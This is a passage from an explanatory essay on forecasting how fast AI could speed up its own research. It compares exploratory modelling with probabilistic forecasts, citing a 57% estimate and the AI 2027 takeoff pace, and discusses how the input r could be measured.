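| What the inputs mean | Values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 are worth testing. | The forecaster gives r a 50% chance of being above 1.2 and no chance of being above 3.6. |
| What the analyst may conclude | With r at 1.0, three years' progress in one year takes a speed-up of about 8. | The chance of three years' progress in one year is 57%, if the model and the distributions are right. |
| What a reader is likely to misread | A result that appears in most runs may look likely, and a result that appears in none may look impossible. | The 57% may look like a measurement, and readers may forget that it assumes constant computing power. |
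| What would prove it wrong | A run that breaks the stated threshold, a measured input outside its range, or evidence that the equations are wrong. | Any of these, or a record of forecasts in which outcomes given a 57% chance happen much more or less often than that. |

Probabilities allow direct comparisons between forecasts. According to Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation, the median takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* implies about six years of progress in eight months. Their own model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that. An exploratory study could show which inputs lead to the *AI 2027* pace, but it could not determine whether that forecast was too fast.

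Real events will test the 57% only weakly. AI may automate its own research only once, and the forecast assumes that the company adds no computing power and that people don't pause to check safety or legal risks. If progress is very fast while the company is adding chips, someone will have to estimate how much of the speedup came from software before scoring the forecast.

Researchers can test some of the inputs much sooner. They can estimate r by comparing the growth of research effort with the improvement in software, and they can measure how much AI already speeds up research. If r turned out to be 5, both the exploratory ranges and the forecaster's distribution would be wrong. If it were 0.5, neither would be refuted, but the forecaster would have to lower the 57%, while the exploratory modeller could leave the table of thresholds unchanged.
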